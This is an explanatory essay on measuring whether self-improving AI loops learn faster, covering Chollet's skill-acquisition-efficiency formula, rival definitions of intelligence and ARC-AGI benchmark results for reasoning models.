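# Skill-acquisition efficiency as a test of self-improvement

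## Gaining skills and learning faster

Skill-acquisition efficiency is the amount of new skill a learner gains for the knowledge and practice it uses. This is different from skill itself. For example, two students, Ana and Ben, each score 80 out of 100 on the same statistics exam, but Ana studied for 10 hours and Ben for 100. They are equally good at statistics at the time of the exam, and their marks don't show who studied longer.

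This doesn't show that Ana learns faster. She may have taken a probability course the year before and already known half the material. To test this, both could study something new, such as the grammar of a language unlike any they know, until they reach 80 again. If Ana needs about 10 hours and Ben about 100, she is the faster learner. If both need about 50, the probability course probably explains the first result, and they differ in what they already knew, not in how well they learn.

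*Skill* is how well a system performs a given task at a given moment, which here is 80 points for each student. A *prior* is information relevant to a task that the system has before it starts learning that task, such as Ana's probability course. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns. Hours of study are a rough measure of a student's experience, while researchers measure a machine's by counting examples, practice games or attempts. Learning faster, in this sense, means needing less experience for the same gain in skill. A program that needs a million practice games to learn a game has learned slowly, even if it plays them all overnight on a thousand computers.

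An *unfamiliar task* is one that neither the system nor its developers could prepare for. The developers matter because they can do the learning on the system's behalf, much as a tutor who had seen an exam could give a student the answers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency ("learning efficiency" for short) and uses chess to make this point. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that also serves for other things. A chess program may play well because its engineers wrote good play into it, in which case its strength is evidence of how clever the engineers were.

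### Three senses of "the system got better"

Suppose three students each take four subjects, one after another. The subjects are equally hard, have nothing in common and are new to all three. Each student studies a subject until they score 80 points. Ben never changes how he studies. After Cleo's first subject, a tutor teaches her to test herself instead of rereading her notes, and she keeps using that method. Dana reviews and changes how she studies after every subject, and each review cuts the hours she needs by a fifth.

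| Student | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Cleo | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Dana | 100 hours | 80 hours | 64 hours | 51 hours |

All three got better. Ben has more skill, since he now knows four subjects instead of one, but a fifth will take him another 100 hours. Cleo has more skill and also learns faster, though her speed rose once and then stayed the same. Dana's learning speed keeps rising because of changes she made.

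Cleo and Dana did about equally well on the fourth subject, and Cleo's total is lower, at 250 hours to Dana's 295. Only the trend in hours per subject shows Dana's improvement. If it continues, she will need 41 hours for the fifth subject, and her total will be lower than Cleo's by the seventh. It also matters who makes the changes. If the tutor had returned after every subject with a better method for Dana, her hours would have fallen in the same way, but the tutor would deserve the credit.

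The subjects must have nothing in common because reusing stored results can look like faster learning. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind on how much work an achievement takes, Peter Sunehag (2026) describes a program that must report whether the number of ones in a string of binary digits is odd or even. Each new string adds one digit to the previous one. A program that starts afresh every time needs n + 1 steps for a string of n digits, while a program that keeps its last answer and its place in the string needs two. Over 100 strings, that reduces the total from 5,150 steps to 200, yet the program is no better at learning anything else. Sunehag therefore treats the growing value of stored work and the growing ability to make further improvements as separate questions.

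### Self-improving loops

A *self-improving loop* is a process that repeatedly uses a system's output to change that system or build its successor. Each version of the system is a *generation*. The *improver* is the part of the loop that proposes and selects the changes. It may be part of the system itself, a fixed search program, or a team of engineers.

Such loops vary widely in scale. In a small loop, a coding program edits its own source, runs the new version on a set of test problems and keeps it if it scores well enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine works roughly this way, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the modified agent it keeps from each round takes part in the next. In a large loop, described in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI systems speed up AI research, which leads to better AI systems that speed it up further. Each generation is a whole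 new model, and people make up much of the improver.

The word "self-improvement" is used even more broadly than that. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same terms applied to systems that reread a draft and fix an error as to systems that rewrite their own code. Correcting a draft changes nothing that carries over to the next task. Chen and colleagues also define improvement by the standard of some evaluator, which may be a set of tests, a human judge or another model. Any claim that a loop improves therefore depends on a particular measure, which is very often a score for skill.

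All three senses can apply to a single machine. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot learning, describes a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. If somebody adds a corrected grasp to its training data, the arm can then make that grasp, so it has gained skill. Somebody could instead change the rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct. If the new rule is good, an arm trained under it will grasp better than an identical arm trained under the old rule for the same number of trials, so the robot learns faster. Whoever or whatever changes the rule is the improver. Its changes may help every time while the improver itself stays the same, like Cleo's tutor. Luo and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for cases in which the improver learns from its past repairs, becomes better at devising the next one,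 and in turn helps to improve itself.

In a self-improvement loop, what one generation learns by experience may become a prior for the next, because the developers have put it into the training data or the code. Later generations can then score higher, and need fewer examples on tasks like the old ones, without being any better at learning. Ana's probability course has the same effect, but in a loop somebody adds another such course with every generation. That is why the comparison depends so much on the new subject, which nobody anticipated.

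The target also has to rise as the system improves. Suppose generation 1 scores 50 on some broad test and needs 1,000 experiments to produce a successor that scores 60. Generation 4, which scores 80, could surely use very few experiments to build a system that scores 60, because the method is already known, but that would only show that an old target has become easy. Sunehag asks whether the successor can make a *comparable further* improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same work. For generation 4, that would roughly mean making an advance as hard as the one from 50 to 60 in fewer than 1,000 experiments.

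He adds that the work needed for a given advance cannot keep falling forever. Work comes in whole steps, and every advance takes at least one, so if an advance takes 1,000 experiments, the number needed can fall at most 999 times in a row. If learning speed keeps rising, it must eventually produce larger advances or advances of another kind.

### What a loop should have to show

A self-improving loop could be required to show more skill, faster learning, or a learning speed that keeps rising because of the loop's own changes. If more skill is enough, the test is easy to pass. A laboratory that trains a model, has it write practice problems, and trains the next model on them would be running a self-improving loop as long as the scores go up.

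Hardly any system would pass a test that requires learning speed to keep rising. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. They place virtually all present systems at the weak level and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one. Requiring faster learning on unfamiliar tasks is an intermediate standard, which an improver that never changes could meet but a loop that only accumulates skill could not.

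The idea behind self-improvement loops is old, and its record is mixed. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires each improvement to make the next one easier, which is a much stronger condition than a rising score. Early programs that could rewrite some of their own hand-written symbolic rules, the best known being Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, made gains and then stalled. Today's loops are built around large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These loops may stall too, even though they learn. Zhang and colleagues report that most of them so far level off quickly. When a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without an outside check its revisions often make the reasoning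 worse.

Recent news seems to point the other way. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though it warned that this figure was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

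This is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI development, but it is less clear which kind of improvement it is evidence for. The measure is skill gained on benchmarks per month, and Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even if each comparable advance takes more work than the last, provided that enough additional work goes in. AI agents writing code around the clock supply additional work. A rate of 1.9 is therefore possible whether models learn unfamiliar tasks much faster than their predecessors did or no faster.

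### ARC-AGI and reasoning models

Telling these possibilities apart requires tasks that nobody could prepare for. Chollet began ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in 2019 to provide such tasks. In the first two versions, each task is a small puzzle made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three worked examples, infers the rule that turns one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out even the goal.

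The tasks in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* are designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. They require no language or school knowledge, only concepts that small children already have, such as that of an object. To make memorization useless, the designers gave every puzzle its own logic and kept the puzzles for official scoring private. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its tasks in advance.

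Reasoning models have made the most striking progress on these puzzles. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar attempts more likely. The rewards come largely from fields such as mathematics and code, where, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes, a program can check the answer automatically. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, counts as the first reasoning model.

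Successive reasoning models have done better on the grid puzzles, but in *ARC-AGI-3* the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that part of the gain comes from training on similar puzzles rather than from faster learning. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until little in the private puzzles is new to it. This procedure is itself a self-improving loop, but it may mostly improve the model's skill at grid puzzles.

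## Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's formula for intelligence distinguishes faster learning from practice on similar tasks, which a score on grid puzzles cannot do. Roughly, a system's result on a task is the skill it reaches times the amount of generalization the task requires, divided by the sum of what the system knew at the start and what it took in while learning. Chollet defines each term exactly, using a simple model of how a system learns a task.

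### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In this model, a *task* is anything that presents a series of situations and scores the responses to them. In chess, a situation is a position on the board. The task also returns feedback, which may be complete, partial or delayed, and has a state that changes with the responses, as a chessboard does after each move.

The *intelligent system* writes a *skill program*, and the program, rather than the system, responds to each situation. When engineers train a neural network to play a video game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

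Learning happens in a *training phase* of repeated rounds. In each round, the task generates a situation. Without seeing it, the system writes a skill program, which responds to the situation. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which the system uses to update itself before the next round. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the *curriculum*. Since it includes the responses, two systems that learn the same task can go through different curricula.

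At the end of training, the system writes a final skill program, which then responds to new situations in the *evaluation phase*. The program can store information as it runs, but it gets no feedback and the system can no longer revise it. Skill is the program's average total score over all possible evaluation runs. This is stricter than a school exam, where a student can still work out something new. Chollet would count that as further training with blank feedback. For simplicity, he assumes the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, but he notes that the definitions can be extended to a system that keeps learning across tasks.

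### Counting information in bits

Chollet measures prior knowledge and experience in a common unit so that they can be added. The unit comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. He writes this length, called algorithmic or Kolmogorov complexity, as H. A million zeros have a low H because a short loop prints them, while a million random binary digits almost certainly have a high H because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that prints a when given b, so it is small if b contains most of a.

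Everything is measured against the shortest skill program that solves the task, abbreviated Sol. Solving a task means reaching a chosen skill threshold, θ (theta). If Sol is 1,000 bits long, one can ask how many of those bits the system had from the start, how many the training data supplied, and how many are explained by neither the system's starting knowledge nor good performance in training.

The first of these gives the *priors*, P:

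P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

IS₀ is the intelligent system before training. If the shortest program that can use IS₀ to print Sol is 800 bits long, the system already contained the other 200 bits, and P is 0.2. Only information relevant to the task counts, so an encyclopedia in the system's memory adds almost nothing to P if the task is a card game.

*Experience*, E, is a sum over the rounds of training:

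E = Σ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

For each round t, the bracket is the number of bits missing before the system sees the new data minus the number still missing once the data are available. Data that are irrelevant or already absorbed add nothing. Chollet imagines a fast learner that gets all it needs from the first ten rounds of a curriculum and a slow one that needs a hundred. E includes ten rounds for the fast learner, even if it goes through all hundred, and a hundred for the slow one. His main warning about experience is that developers can raise a system's skill simply by giving the system more experience. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

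The last quantity is *generalization difficulty*, GD. It requires a second reference program, TrainSol, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations alone.

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

GD is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had TrainSol and the initial system. (The paper describes GD as the share that these "explain", but its formula gives the unexplained share, and the rest of the argument depends on that reading.) If the simplest program that fits the training situations also passes the evaluation, GD is zero and the task requires no generalization.

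The simplest program that fits the training data often fails on new data, as Chollet shows with points on a line labelled true or false. In training, a learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest programs that fits both points is "true if the number is above zero". In the evaluation, this program mislabels −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores all past points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. A program that is ready for new situations has to store information that was useless in the old ones, which makes it longer.

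Including IS₀ in GD makes the measure *developer-aware*. If the developers foresaw the evaluation and built in what it requires, the solution is already in IS₀ and GD falls towards zero, even if the system never encountered such a situation in training.

### The formula and a worked example

The intelligence of a system over a set of tasks, which Chollet calls its scope, is then:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

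The fraction at the end is the task's generalization difficulty divided by the amount of information the system had. The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill θ, and Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches θ only half the time therefore gets about half the score it would get if it always did. ω (omega) is the value that the evaluators place on reaching θ in this task, and it also puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale. A second version of the formula replaces θ with the highest skill that the system can reach.

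In an invented example, the only task is a new board game, and value, skill and curriculum probability are all set to 1, which leaves only GD / (P + E). The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both learn to play well enough to reach the threshold, but B's developers had already trained it on similar games.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits it has at the start | 200 (P = 0.2) | 700 (P = 0.7) |
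| Bits it receives in training | 300 (E = 0.3) | 100 (E = 0.1) |
| Bits left to generalize | 500 (GD = 0.5) | 100 (GD = 0.1) |
| Score | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |

The two systems would score the same on a test of skill. If the evaluators counted only new experience, B would look three times as efficient as A. Under Chollet's formula, A scores eight times as high as B, because B started with most of the solution and had little left to generalize.

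A can solve the game even though its priors and experience cover only half of the solution, because Sol is only a reference for measurement. A system does not have to be able to produce that program, and A may have found a different one that works. The three shares also need not add up to 1, and B's do not. This is because E counts what the training data revealed, and partial feedback can reveal less than is contained in TrainSol, the program that would have done best in training.

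Priors affect the score twice. They are in the denominator, and they also limit the numerator. Additional information can never make the shortest program longer, apart from the few bits it takes to ignore that information. Somebody who has both TrainSol and the initial system therefore needs no more bits to write Sol than somebody who has the initial system alone:

H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) ≤ H(Sol | IS₀), up to a small constant

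Dividing both sides by H(Sol) turns the left side into GD and the right side into 1 − P. GD therefore cannot exceed 1 − P, and the score in the example cannot exceed (1 − P) / (P + E). For B, with priors of 0.7 and experience of 0.1, the limit is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. Even if B had needed no experience, the limit would have been about 0.43, less than half of A's score. At P = 0.9, no system can score above about 0.11.

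So B's low score is not evidence that B learns badly. B might be an excellent learner that already knew the game too well for its learning ability to show. As with Ana and her probability course, only an unfamiliar task could show how well it learns. In a self-improving loop, this problem can get worse with every generation as priors accumulate.

Chollet calls working out P in full generally impractical. To compare real systems, he recommends choosing ones with similar priors, testing them on tasks that all of them can learn, and fixing one threshold of skill. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience, on average, to reach the threshold.

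### Knowledge and ways of learning

Not every prior should count against a system. Chollet distinguishes three kinds in humans. Reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, are too specific to matter for AI. *Knowledge priors* are built-in facts about the world, such as that objects still exist when out of sight. *Meta-learning priors* govern how a person turns experience into knowledge, and may include the assumptions that causes have effects, that things are continuous in space and time, and that complicated things consist of simpler parts.

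Chollet wants a test to control for knowledge, since a system with more of it has a head start, but not for ways of learning, which he regards as intelligence itself. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge also helps a learner acquire skills. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, for example, could count as either knowledge or a way of learning.

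The formula does not separate what a system knows from how well it learns. IS₀ includes the system's procedure for writing skill programs and its rule for updating itself, so a way of learning that favours the right solution raises P just as a stored fact does. The effect is small for a short, general learning rule. A rule that takes 50 bits to write down can hold only about 50 bits of information about any solution, which adds at most about 0.05 to P for a 1,000-bit task. The problem is harder for large neural networks, because the same billions of parameters store both what the network knows and how it uses new examples, and there is no agreed way to separate the two. If a new generation of a model needs fewer examples, its developers may say that it learns better and a critic may say that it knows more, and the formula cannot settle the disagreement.

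To make comparisons with people fair, Chollet proposes that a test should assume only the knowledge humans are born with, and should list it. He takes the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology with four parts:

- objects, which hold together, persist, and affect one another by contact
- agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently
- small numbers, which one can compare, add and subtract
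- elementary geometry, including distance, direction, and inside and outside

This rules out even arrows, whose meaning people have to learn. Chollet argues that the list is probably short, because evolution can encode in genes only what stays true over very long periods. He also argues that humans share most of the list with other primates, but admits that psychologists have not settled what is innate. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, notes that the psychologists behind the theory, Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, consider a possible fifth system, for recognizing social partners. An error in the list would distort comparisons between people and machines, but would matter less when comparing two machines that both had the item in question or both lacked it.

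### Human tasks or all tasks

The value ω lets evaluators decide which tasks matter, and Chollet gives a value of zero to those that are irrelevant to human life. This is his main disagreement with an earlier formal definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put forward in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a single scale for every possible agent, and they measured an agent by the reward it can expect across all environments that a computer could simulate. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The total reward in any one environment never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is:

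Υ = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity as H. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting keeps the sum finite and rewards agents for following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

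Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, a complicated environment with a tiny weight. A primitive program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since it earns a little reward in almost every environment. Chollet's definition would also rate Deep Blue low, but because its engineers supplied the skill. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on where an agent's ability comes from. If engineers gave an agent stored answers for many simple environments, the resulting reward would count in full. The formula therefore measures general skill, and learning raises the score only by increasing reward.

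One of Chollet's reasons for preferring human tasks is the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. But the theorem gives every problem equal weight, and Chollet grants that this doesn't describe problems in the real universe. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments far more weight, so the theorem is weak evidence against it.

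Chollet's stronger evidence that general intelligence has a limited scope comes from people. Humans cannot hold enough in mind to multiply ten-digit numbers easily, and they are effectively unable to solve navigation puzzles in four dimensions. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but cannot survive on Venus, yet fitness is still a useful concept as long as one says which activities it covers.

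Legg and Hutter could not say how well a human would do on their scale, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from the senses. This makes the scale hard to use for comparing machines with people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to a more basic part of the definition, its appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend that appeal with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, although a certain polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The intuition is sound in that case, but the example of the points on a line shows that the simplest rule that fits the past can also fail.

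A measure limited to human tasks has critics too. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) review seven definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reject them all. They call Legg and Hutter's unfeasible because no agent with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as "general" only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. They argue that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program.

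Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that brains are extremely general, in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data. That seems right, but the argument is about the word "general", which Chollet's formula doesn't need. Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, is close to Chollet's. The main difference is that they also want to include important tasks that humans are very bad at, which his formula allows, since an evaluator could give such tasks a high ω.

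The choice of values can change which system ranks first. Suppose A scores 1.0 on the board game and 0.2 on a navigation task, while B scores 0.125 and 1.5. If both tasks have a value of 1, B wins, with an average of 0.81 to A's 0.6. If navigation is worth a fifth as much as the game, A wins, with 0.52 to 0.21. Chollet calls these values subjective. They do little harm as long as the evaluators set them before seeing the results. For a loop, they should also stay the same from one generation to the next.

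### Whether anybody can calculate it

No program can compute H for every string, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge the same difficulty with K. Gurevich adds that no computable function always stays within a fixed distance of H. Someone who finds a 1,200-bit program for a task knows that the shortest one is no longer than that, but in general cannot prove that no 900-bit program exists.

Gurevich's other criticism concerns the choice of programming language. Chollet relies on the standard result that switching languages changes H by no more than a constant. That constant matters little when comparing two very long programs, but GD is a ratio, and a large constant can change a ratio completely. In Gurevich's example, the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or nearly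 1, so the same easy task is rated extremely hard.

The same change would alter the example of A and B. Adding a million bits to every H leaves the differences in P and E unchanged, but makes both shares tiny because the total is so large. A's score rises from 1.0 to about 2,000 and B's from 0.125 to about 1,250, so A still leads, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 8. Nobody would seriously choose such a language, and Gurevich agrees that one could, in principle, fix a language with as little built-in information as possible. The scores would still make sense only relative to that language, so "eight times as intelligent" has no absolute meaning.

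Gurevich also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism, and concludes that the approach does not really depend on it, though the mathematics can still serve as motivation. This seems fair. In practice, the formula is useful for deciding what a test should hold constant, and the recommendation to compare systems with similar priors at the same threshold follows from it without anyone calculating H.

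Chollet admits that he did not measure the generalization difficulty of his own puzzles, and he hoped to estimate it later from how well people do on them. Another option is to use artificial tasks whose difficulty the designer controls. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses a family of small worlds governed by combinations of rules. The difficulty of the generalization depends on how many rules, and which ones, the designers keep out of training. The difficulty of such tests is easy to measure, but the tests are narrow. Most of the levels in that study require what Chollet calls *local generalization*, the handling of new cases of a known kind. The hardest level is a small step towards *broad generalization*, the handling of a whole category of tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee.

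### Computing power, time and energy

H is the length of a program, regardless of how long the program runs. The formula therefore gives the same score to a system that finds the rule of a puzzle immediately and to one that tries a billion candidate rules against the same three examples, if both start with the same priors. Checking more candidates takes more computing power but adds no information about the task.

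Chollet lists several kinds of efficiency, besides efficiency with information, that the definition could include: the computation needed to run a skill program, the computation needed to produce it, the time and energy this takes, and the risk a learner runs while gaining experience. A child who learns about traffic by being hit by cars learns inefficiently in terms of risk, even if it takes few accidents. Chollet focused on information because he considered it the most useful angle for AI research at the time, and he suggested that in many settings it is also a proxy for energy and risk.

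Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information, which is a poor stand-in for cost in recent AI systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. That figure comes from an analysis of cost against performance, and Chollet's formula leaves out cost, though the survey presents the figure as confirmation of his framework. The figure does show that a complete account of learning efficiency needs at least two numbers, one for information and one for computing. A developer with a large budget can improve information efficiency by spending more on computing.

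### Other definitions of intelligence

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) compares six definitions using Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency departs too far from what people mean by the word. Many studies show that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. He adds that machines can quickly memorize hundreds of thousands of items, which would already make them far more intelligent than humans.

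The argument about children has some force, since most people would call a knowledgeable adult more intelligent than a quick child. The argument about machines is weaker. Memorizing many items takes a lot of experience, and a task that can be passed by memorizing has almost no generalization difficulty, so the formula would give the system a low score. Chen also takes the definition to assume unlimited data and computing power, whereas Chollet started from the point that unlimited data let developers increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

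Chen's best objection is that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down at 90 per cent, while another starts slowly but is faster from there on. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on the skill threshold chosen. Chollet's formula can be applied at any threshold, but no threshold is the correct one, so a careful comparison would report results at more than one.

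*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) does not require an intelligent system to learn. Its example is a frozen language model, which can no longer change but reliably gives correct answers on some subject. By that definition the model is intelligent within its subject, and Chollet's measure describes a separate dimension, how ability changes over time. In Chollet's terms the frozen model is a skill program. The two sides agree about what the model can do and disagree only about which of its properties to call "intelligence".

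The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in a reply that Gurevich prints, doubts that any model can match a word as broad as "intelligence" and asks what real phenomenon Chollet's model is supposed to capture. Chollet writes that many definitions may be valid in different contexts, and that he means his to be useful for research, not to win consensus. A reader who rejects it as a definition of intelligence can still accept it as an account of efficient learning.

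Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats the choice between such definitions as partly a choice of values, which further evidence about AI systems will not settle. He sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, economic value, position on a scale of capabilities, matching an educated adult's profile on psychological tests, or efficiency in acquiring skills. He rates the last family highly for being testable and for demanding breadth, but says that nobody has yet checked his ratings independently.

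He also considers the sharpest criticism of Chollet's approach to be that it may define general intelligence so narrowly around one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures a talent for those puzzles. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a failure reveals a real gap, and he calls this reply reasonable. Chollet's formula applies to any task with a score, from board games to laboratory work, so the criticism concerns ARC-AGI as a way of estimating learning efficiency. The criticism is stronger once developers can generate millions of similar puzzles.

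## Reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI's scoring puzzles are secret, so a solver should not have seen them before. But developers have been able to practise on public puzzles of the same type since 2019. This could prepare a solver for the secret puzzles, just as solving many crosswords prepares someone for a new one. A high score is evidence of fast learning only to the extent that such practice doesn't help.

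### The puzzles and the secret sets

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* illustrates ARC-AGI-1 with a puzzle in which each input grid contains red line segments. The output grid has light-blue diamonds around the segments, symmetrical about each line. The solver sees two such pairs and has to produce the output for a new input, without being told that the puzzle is about lines, diamonds or symmetry. It has two attempts to get every cell right.

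Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A person sees the colours, while a language model usually receives rows of digits from 0 to 9. Chollet and colleagues report that every puzzle has at least two worked examples.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. When ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmarks, launched it in March 2025, it divided the puzzles into four sets:

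- 1,000 public training puzzles, which introduce the concepts that a solver will need (Chollet and colleagues later gave the number as 400)
- 120 public evaluation puzzles, which developers can use to test their systems
- 120 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models
- 120 private puzzles, which it uses only for the final scoring of its contest

The semi-private puzzles are less secret than the private ones because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. Contest entries run without internet access on about $50 of computing.

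Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from practicing on similar puzzles. ARC Prize designed the three evaluation sets to be similar, using results from more than 400 people to match their difficulty so that scores would be comparable. What a developer learns from the public evaluation puzzles should therefore also be useful on the secret ones. This means that whether a puzzle is unfamiliar depends on when a system is tested on it as well as on who has seen it. Few developers could have prepared for ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, but all of them had had the chance a year later.

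Everyone who tries the diamond puzzle gets the same two examples, so in Chollet's formula all solvers have the same experience. The score is the skill a system reaches with that experience. If two systems also had the same priors, the one with the higher score would be the more efficient learner. But ARC Prize cannot control the priors of commercial models, because companies choose the training data. One model may have been trained on a million puzzles with lines and symmetry, and another on none.

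### Scores and costs

Language models without a reasoning phase do badly on these puzzles. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, scored 10.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize published results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The preview scored 75.7 per cent in a setting with limited computing, and ARC Prize later put the cost at $200 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives $4,500 per puzzle for o3, presumably for a setting that used far more computing.

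ARC Prize then built ARC-AGI-2 around weaknesses it had found in reasoning models. The models had trouble with symbols that stand for something, rules that affect one another, and rules that change with context. ARC Prize also removed the puzzles that entrants to a 2020 contest had solved, because brute-force search could find the answers. It estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4 per cent on the new set, and the version OpenAI released scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent.

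| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low compute | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (X-High) | – | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | above 96% | 84.6% | $13.62 |
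| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the February 2026 figures from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and the Claude Opus 5 figures from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). For the other models since July, ARC Prize lists scores but not costs. The highest ARC-AGI-2 score on that list is GPT-6.2's 95.8 per cent, from 17 November.

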